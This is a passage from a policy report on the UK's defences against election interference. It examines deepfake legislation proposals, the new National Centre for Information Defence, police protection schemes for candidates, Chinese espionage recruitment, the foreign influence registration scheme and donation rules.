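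In January 2026 a Labour peer told the Lords it was "concerning" that Ofcom, which enforces these duties, had taken no action over foreign interference. In the exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief, the minister replied by citing Jarvis's work on a plan against political interference and espionage, and did not mention Ofcom. Later that year RUSI's researchers described enforcement of the Act as a whole as "slow at best". This may be partly because the offence is hard to prove. Ofcom also regulates platforms' systems and does not rule on individual posts, so even a more active regulator would not order the video's removal on Monday, though it might investigate afterwards why the platform had left it up.

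The Act is also under American pressure. Monaghan cites a PoliticsHome report that senior British officials were called to the US embassy and challenged over it. A government source described this as "routine engagement". Baroness Jones had told the committee in 2025 that the Act was not up for negotiation.

Even if every platform removed the video by Monday evening, many voters would already have seen it. The Election Cell would bring the relevant officials together, but Full Fact's *Create a transparent protocol for managing electoral information incidents* points out that Britain has no public, independent procedure for dealing with serious incidents of this kind. Such a procedure would settle in advance who tells the public and when. It would also protect ministers, because they are usually candidates themselves and their opponents would accuse them of taking sides.

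### Proposals to ban or label political deepfakes

Campaigners and MPs have tried to fill these gaps through the Representation of the People Bill, the government's main election law. Florence Eshalomi, the minister for democracy, led the bill through its Commons debate in September 2026 (Hansard, *Representation of the People Bill*, 2026). The proposals vary considerably in what they would forbid.

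The narrowest proposal would amend section 106 to cover deepfakes expressly. The Electoral Commission called for this in April 2025, and Full Fact supports it. An MP quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* wanted the section to "explicitly criminalise the use of AI and deepfakes to smear candidates". Full Fact also wants certain campaigners to label any material that manipulates a politician's voice or image, stating who promoted it and on whose behalf, or face civil penalties. Freeman's proposal goes beyond elections. Writing for PoliticsHome, he called for "a fundamental right to identity protection in the digital age".

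When the Lords debated the Bill on 30 November 2026, several peers called for an outright ban on AI-generated fake video or audio of politicians and candidates. Baroness Hazarika, a Labour peer, cited the Connolly and Freeman videos. The government rejected the idea, saying there was no "reliable" way to tell what is real online, Mortimer reports.

The unreliability of detection software is a decent argument against making platforms block AI content automatically, because they would take down genuine footage, including footage that politicians would want removed. It is a poor argument against a criminal offence, because a court can hear from the candidate, look at who posted the video and decide whether the maker knew it was false. Courts already convict forgers without an infallible test for forgery. The government had also been working on detection for well over a year and a half by then,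 so its answer suggests that the tools still aren't good enough for ministers to base a law on.

Full Fact had made the campaigners' case in its briefing for the Bill's second reading, which argued that realistic fakes are now cheap and quick to make and that the Bill did not address them. Its chief executive, Chris Morris, told MPs in March that the Bill "falls significantly short of its original aims" (Full Fact, 2026). The Bill does, however, strengthen the Commission's enforcement powers and extend the rules on stating who is behind online campaign material. The charity's version of section 106 largely avoids the ministers' objection, because the offence would depend on whether a statement was false, without anyone first having to prove that AI had made it.

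Free speech is a stronger objection to the broad ban. A law against every deepfake of a politician would catch satire, and platforms facing penalties would have good reason to remove anything doubtful. An offence limited to knowingly false statements of fact would not cover most jokes, though candidates could still use it to threaten their critics. Labelling rules would restrict speech less, but mostly honest campaigners would comply, and whoever made the false withdrawal video would probably not have labelled it. The section 106 amendment looks like the best of these proposals, but it would do little to speed up removal unless Parliament also made the offence a priority offence for platforms.

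### The National Centre for Information Defence

Burnham announced the National Centre for Information Defence at the United Nations in September 2026. It will "detect, attribute and disrupt" information attacks by hostile states. *UK gears up for fight against Russia’s disinformation machine* (Markovic, 2026) reports that AI-driven fakes will be among its targets. On Burnham's description, the centre would deal with a fake withdrawal video made for Russia but not one made by a British prankster. On the first morning, nobody would know who had made the video and so whether it fell within the centre's remit.

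Martin's report of the announcement gives no budget for the centre and mentions neither the Taskforce nor Jarvis. The Prime Minister's office said more information would follow. The Cabinet Office, which is understood to be leading the early work, already updates the Taskforce on foreign interference. The centre might well do the same, but that is a guess.

It is also unclear what "disrupt" means. Britain has used sanctions, web domain seizures and police action against foreign influence networks, and offensive hacking against Islamic State propaganda. Different bodies hold these powers, and the government has not said which powers the centre would have. Sophie Williams-Dunning of RUSI told Martin that a unit within the Cabinet Office would be very different from an agency that answers to Parliament, which she hoped the centre would grow into. Chatham House's *In the UK’s fight against foreign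 disinformation* (2026) calls the centre vital, but argues that Britain must also make better use of its existing resources.

Nigel Farage called the disinformation unit a "Ministry of Truth". Hurfurt (2026) raises a similar worry in *Burnham's disinformation unit could repeat Covid-era censorship*, citing the record of earlier British units, which included military surveillance of MPs and accusations that newspapers were spreading disinformation. That record is a good reason to set strict limits on the unit. One model is the French agency Viginum, which deals only with foreign operations that use fake accounts, bots or similar methods. It does not investigate domestic actors or decide whether individual claims are true.

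Jankowicz (2026), in *The UK Gets Serious About Countering Disinformation*, sees no evidence for the censorship charge but thinks Burnham invited it. Jankowicz, who led an American disinformation board that collapsed in 2022 after similar attacks, argues that Burnham should have said plainly what the centre would not do, such as censor domestic speech. Jankowicz also thinks Burnham made matters worse by citing far-right narratives as an example of what Russia amplifies, because this gave people on the right a reason to distrust the centre before it existed.

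## How candidates and political institutions are protected

Two MPs were murdered within five years of each other, Jo Cox in 2016 and Sir David Amess in 2021, and much of the Taskforce's practical work aims to prevent another such murder. A candidate who receives a death threat has a clearer route to help than one who finds a deepfake of herself online, because police forces have officers whose job is to deal with threats to politicians.

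### Police contacts and private security

Operation Bridger is a network of police officers in forces across the UK who act as MPs' local contacts on security. During the 2024 general election, they also supported other candidates. Operation Ford does similar work for councillors, mayors, and police and crime commissioners. It grew out of an expansion of Bridger in February 2024, when the Conservative government put another £31 million into protecting MPs and local representatives. Operation Regency supplied private security at general election events. The Home Office paid for it and decided each request based on risk and threat.

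In a March 2026 statement reproduced by Westminster Brief, Jarvis explained how to use Operations Bridger and Ford. An MP in immediate danger should ring 999, mention Operation Bridger and use an SOS fob. For anything less urgent, the MP should ring 101 or report online, again mentioning Bridger, and tell the local Bridger contact. Councillors, mayors and commissioners should mention Ford instead, and the force's adviser for elected officials takes the case. First-time candidates in 2024 had to work out more for themselves, relying on guidance on the Electoral Commission's website for how to reach a Bridger contact.

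Much depended on candidates hearing about these protections in time. Security agencies held webinars in January 2024, and the government published updated advice online in March. But the three national police briefings took place on 14 June, a week after the list of candidates became final and 20 days before the vote. Independents and candidates whose parties picked them late had very little time to arrange protection.

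### How many candidates used it

In April 2025, Jarvis wrote to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that Regency had provided private security for 206 candidates at 532 events during the campaign. Those candidates were about 4.6% of the 4,515 who stood, and had security at an average of about two and a half events each. Police briefings drew 1,084 people, equivalent to 24% of candidates, although Jarvis warned that some may have been representatives. In its reply, the committee described all 1,084 as candidates, "slightly less than a quarter" of the total, and mentioned his caveat only in a footnote. The share of candidates who attended in person was probably lower.

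The 4.6% figure is hard to judge without knowing how many people asked for security and didn't get it, and how many received threats but never asked. Jarvis gave neither number. A low figure is not necessarily a failure, because many candidates had no realistic chance of winning and may have attracted little hostility. The briefing figure is more worrying, because every candidate could attend and most apparently neither went nor sent anyone.

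The committee had also asked Jarvis how successful the schemes were. He replied that Bridger officers had worked hard, but acknowledged that uneven support had prompted his letter to chief constables. In December 2024, he had said that candidates experienced "completely unacceptable levels of intimidation and harassment".

In July 2025 the committee asked for officials to contact candidates repeatedly before, during and after elections, and to keep chasing new MPs who did not take up the offer in their first months. It thought the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber security agency, needed enough resources to do this. Repeated contact is sensible because a candidate who ignores an email during a campaign may well read one sent three months earlier.

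Jarvis's later measures addressed uneven policing more than the need for repeated contact with candidates. By March 2026 every force had a superintendent coordinating Bridger, and the government was working with police bodies on stronger guidance for frontline officers. He also announced new security guidance for candidates in the May elections, but this does not replace calling candidates to check whether they have followed it.

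### The measures of March 2026

Much of Jarvis's statement on 12 March 2026 responded to the Speaker's Conference, a cross-party group that the Speaker of the Commons set up in October 2024. The group produced two reports in 2025 with more than 60 recommendations, some for political parties and social media companies. Jarvis announced or confirmed five main measures.

| Measure | What it involves | Status |
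|---|---|---|
| Advisers for elected officials | 66 full-time, Home Office-funded staff supporting Operation Ford | In place when Jarvis spoke |
| National police lead | Deputy Chief Constable Chris Balmer of Cambridgeshire police | Appointed by the time Jarvis spoke |
| Threat assessment centre | Brings together intelligence on incidents aimed at locally elected representatives | Promised in time for the May 2026 elections |
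| Limits on protests at homes | A new offence covering the homes of public office holders | Still part of a bill, the Crime and Policing Bill, when Jarvis spoke |
| Longer sentences | Courts would treat it as an aggravating factor that the victim was a politician, candidate, campaigner, member of their staff or electoral official | Not yet law: the Lords were still debating the Representation of the People Bill in late November 2026 |

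Jarvis had extended Ford to all elected representatives in England, Scotland and Wales. Those nations have 44 territorial police forces, so 66 advisers average one and a half per force. Northern Ireland has separate arrangements, and Jarvis offered extra support there where possible.

Longer sentences apply only after a conviction, so they would not have helped one Labour MP who spoke in the same debate. She told Jarvis that prosecutors had thrown out her case because she was an MP, and that she had been told to have thicker skin. The guidance for police officers might help more if it leads them to take the first complaint seriously.

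The government does not appear to have published figures for May 2026 to compare with those from 2024. The Electoral Commission's findings on confidence and turnout concerned voters, so they are not evidence that candidates were safer. It would be useful to know how many candidates attended briefings, how many reported threats and how the police responded.

Katie Lam welcomed much of the statement but warned that the policing of real crimes must not "stray into the policing of free speech". Jarvis responded on police independence and regretted that she had raised matters outside his statement, mainly the government's plans on community cohesion. He didn't address the free speech point directly, but he had said earlier that peaceful protest was a cherished right and that harassment and intimidation were "not political expression".

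Lam's concern deserved a fuller answer. Jarvis asked MPs to report incidents even when they fell below the criminal threshold, because each report helps the authorities understand the threat. The reports could help the police notice when one person's messages are becoming more menacing. But the police will also hold information about people who have broken no law, and Jarvis did not say what limits would apply to it.

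### Chinese recruitment and the action plan

The other part of this work is countering foreign states that want information or influence. On 18 November 2025, MI5 warned MPs, peers and parliamentary staff that Chinese intelligence officers were trying to recruit people with access to sensitive information. The government's press release, *Action to disrupt and deter threats to UK*, describes two online profiles of headhunters who MI5 believed were working for those officers. The headhunters built relationships with their targets on sites like LinkedIn.

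In his statement to MPs that day, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *China Espionage* (2025), Jarvis said that economists, consultants, officials and think-tank staff had also been targets. He said China had a low threshold for what it considered valuable and gathered individual pieces of information to build a wider picture. A parliamentary researcher could therefore hand over something useful without thinking of it as secret.

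He then announced a Counter Political Interference and Espionage Action Plan, which he would coordinate. The Taskforce would organise security briefings for the political parties and the devolved governments by the end of the year, and all candidates in the May 2026 elections would get new guidance in January. The National Protective Security Authority, which advises on physical and personnel security, would work with professional networking sites to make them harder for foreign agents to use. The plan also included a campaign against the cover companies and other intermediaries that foreign states hide behind.

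On 4 March 2026, Jarvis reported to Parliament after police arrested three men on suspicion of assisting a foreign intelligence service, in a case relating to China. He and the heads of MI5 and the National Cyber Security Centre had briefed the political parties' chief executives in January, according to Westminster Brief's *Security Update* (2026). Officials were also planning work with think tanks and charities, which a foreign state could use to influence policy secretly.

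The plan included a power to designate bodies that act on behalf of foreign states, similar to the government's power to proscribe, or ban, terrorist groups. The Home Office's *New powers to crack down on hostile foreign state organisations* (2026) announced the bill containing the new power on 9 June. Once the Home Secretary designates an organisation, it becomes a crime to express support for it, assist it or take its money, with sentences of up to 14 years.

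In July the Home Secretary designated three organisations, subject to Parliament's approval: Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a group the IRGC had directed, and the GRU Volunteer Corps, which Russian military intelligence controls. None of the three works mainly in disinformation. The Home Office's *Support for IRGC outlawed in crackdown on foreign state proxies* (2026) links them mainly to arson, sabotage and attacks on Jewish communities.

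The power to designate groups could still help against online campaigns, because prosecutors do not have to prove a designated group's connection to a foreign power in every case. They would still have to identify someone working for the group and find a suspect within reach of a British court. Jarvis had also promised higher maximum penalties for election interference offences. He did not say how much higher, but no increase is likely to deter an operator in Moscow.

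Little of the money announced that November was for elections. The £170 million was to renew the encrypted technology that officials use for sensitive work, which may prevent leaks from government but does not protect a candidate's phone. The £130 million was for several projects, including helping businesses protect their intellectual property and strengthening counter-terrorism police's ability to enforce the National Security Act. The police work is relevant to elections because the Act contains the foreign interference offence. Jarvis did not say how much of the £130 million the police would get, so neither sum can accurately be called election security funding.

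### The register of foreign influence

The Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, the focus of the JCNSS's complaint about China, tackles covert influence by requiring disclosure. People must register if any foreign state directs them to influence British politics, for example by lobbying MPs or candidates. Those working for a state in the enhanced tier must register a wider range of activities. The Independent's *Scheme to register foreign agents comes into force* gives the maximum sentence for failing to register as two years, or five for the enhanced tier.

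Like the committee, the Conservative shadow minister Alicia Kearns objected to China's absence from that tier. In November 2025 she pointed out that Jarvis had just accused China of using proxy organisations, and said this was "literally why" her party had introduced the scheme. Jarvis replied that the government had not yet decided about China. In April 2026 he added that the scheme was "a relatively new tool" and that the government wanted to get the most operational use out of it. Hanson (2026), in *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme*, gave nearly the same answer on 21 May, when China was still outside the enhanced tier.

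Ministers have not explained the delay well. Jarvis told MPs in March 2026, "We do not trade off security for economic access." The minister who repeated his statement in the Lords then said that decisions on the enhanced tier involved interests "including but not limited to security considerations". If trade is one of those other interests, there is a trade-off, and it would be better for ministers to admit and defend it.

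For elections alone, China's omission from the enhanced tier matters less than has been argued, because anyone lobbying candidates on Beijing's instructions already has to register under the ordinary tier. The enhanced tier would make more difference to activities that are not political in themselves, such as gathering information through a consultancy, which is closer to what MI5 described in its alert. It would also give prosecutors a simpler charge when they could prove that someone was working for China but not that they were spying.

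There is little evidence yet of how well the register works. Jarvis (2026), in *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme*, reported 11 public entries as of 5 March, eight months after the register opened, and declined to say how many were unpublished. The government promised a first annual report as soon as practicable after 30 June 2026, with totals for registrations and criminal charges. Even full compliance would have limited effects because, as Jarvis said in another answer that month, the scheme "does not regulate the activity of foreign actors".

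### Money from abroad

Nathan Gill's bribery case prompted a separate inquiry into political finance. Reed, as the minister responsible for election law, commissioned it in December 2025 from Philip Rycroft, a former senior civil servant (Reed, 2026, *Report from the Independent Review into Countering Foreign Financial Influence and Interference*). Rycroft gave his findings to Reed and Jarvis, and the government published them on 25 March 2026.

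The weaknesses in the rules on political donations were well known. The JCNSS had cited an estimate by Transparency International UK, an anti-corruption group, that almost £1 in £10 donated to parties and their members came from unknown or questionable sources. Unincorporated associations, a loose legal form of organisation that many clubs use, can donate to parties without checking whether their own donors would be allowed to donate.

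The Representation of the People Bill would require recipients of donations to assess the risks before accepting them. A clause recorded in Hansard in September 2026 would treat any cryptoasset donation to a party as coming from someone who is not allowed to give, so the party could not keep it. Rangarajan told MPs in November that the Bill would close long-standing weaknesses but that "several things should be strengthened" in its finance rules. Rangarajan also thought the time for training parties, candidates and volunteers was tight. Kambo (2026), in *Loose ends*, counts almost 300 government amendments, one of them five pages long. Rules this complicated may catch out honest volunteer treasurers more easily than foreign states with good lawyers.

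### Which measures would hinder an AI-assisted operation

Account security would probably help most. An attacker who gets into a candidate's real account can post a deepfake from it, and her followers would have little reason to doubt it. The attacker could also steal genuine emails and release them with forged ones mixed in. The Russian group Star Blizzard relied on spear-phishing, which means sending messages tailored to trick one person into giving up access. AI makes such messages quicker to write in fluent English, but a physical security key will stop most attempts to steal a login, however convincing the message is.

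Briefings on impersonation are useful for a similar reason. The government did not say that AI was involved in the two headhunter profiles, and a person could easily run both by hand. But the habit of checking who is behind an approach would also protect a campaign office that gets a phone call in a cloned copy of the candidate's voice. Work with networking sites could help too, because AI lets one operator run far more false profiles. These measures depend on reaching candidates and their staff, so the JCNSS's request for repeated contact is more relevant to AI than most of the new criminal penalties.

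The donation rules, the register and the limits on protests address other dangers and would do little to stop somebody making or spreading a fake. Bridger and Ford cannot get a video taken down either, but they may matter a great deal once people believe it. If a fake like the one of the Scottish Labour councillor talking about refugees brought angry strangers to the councillor's door, the local Ford adviser would be the right person to contact about the threat.
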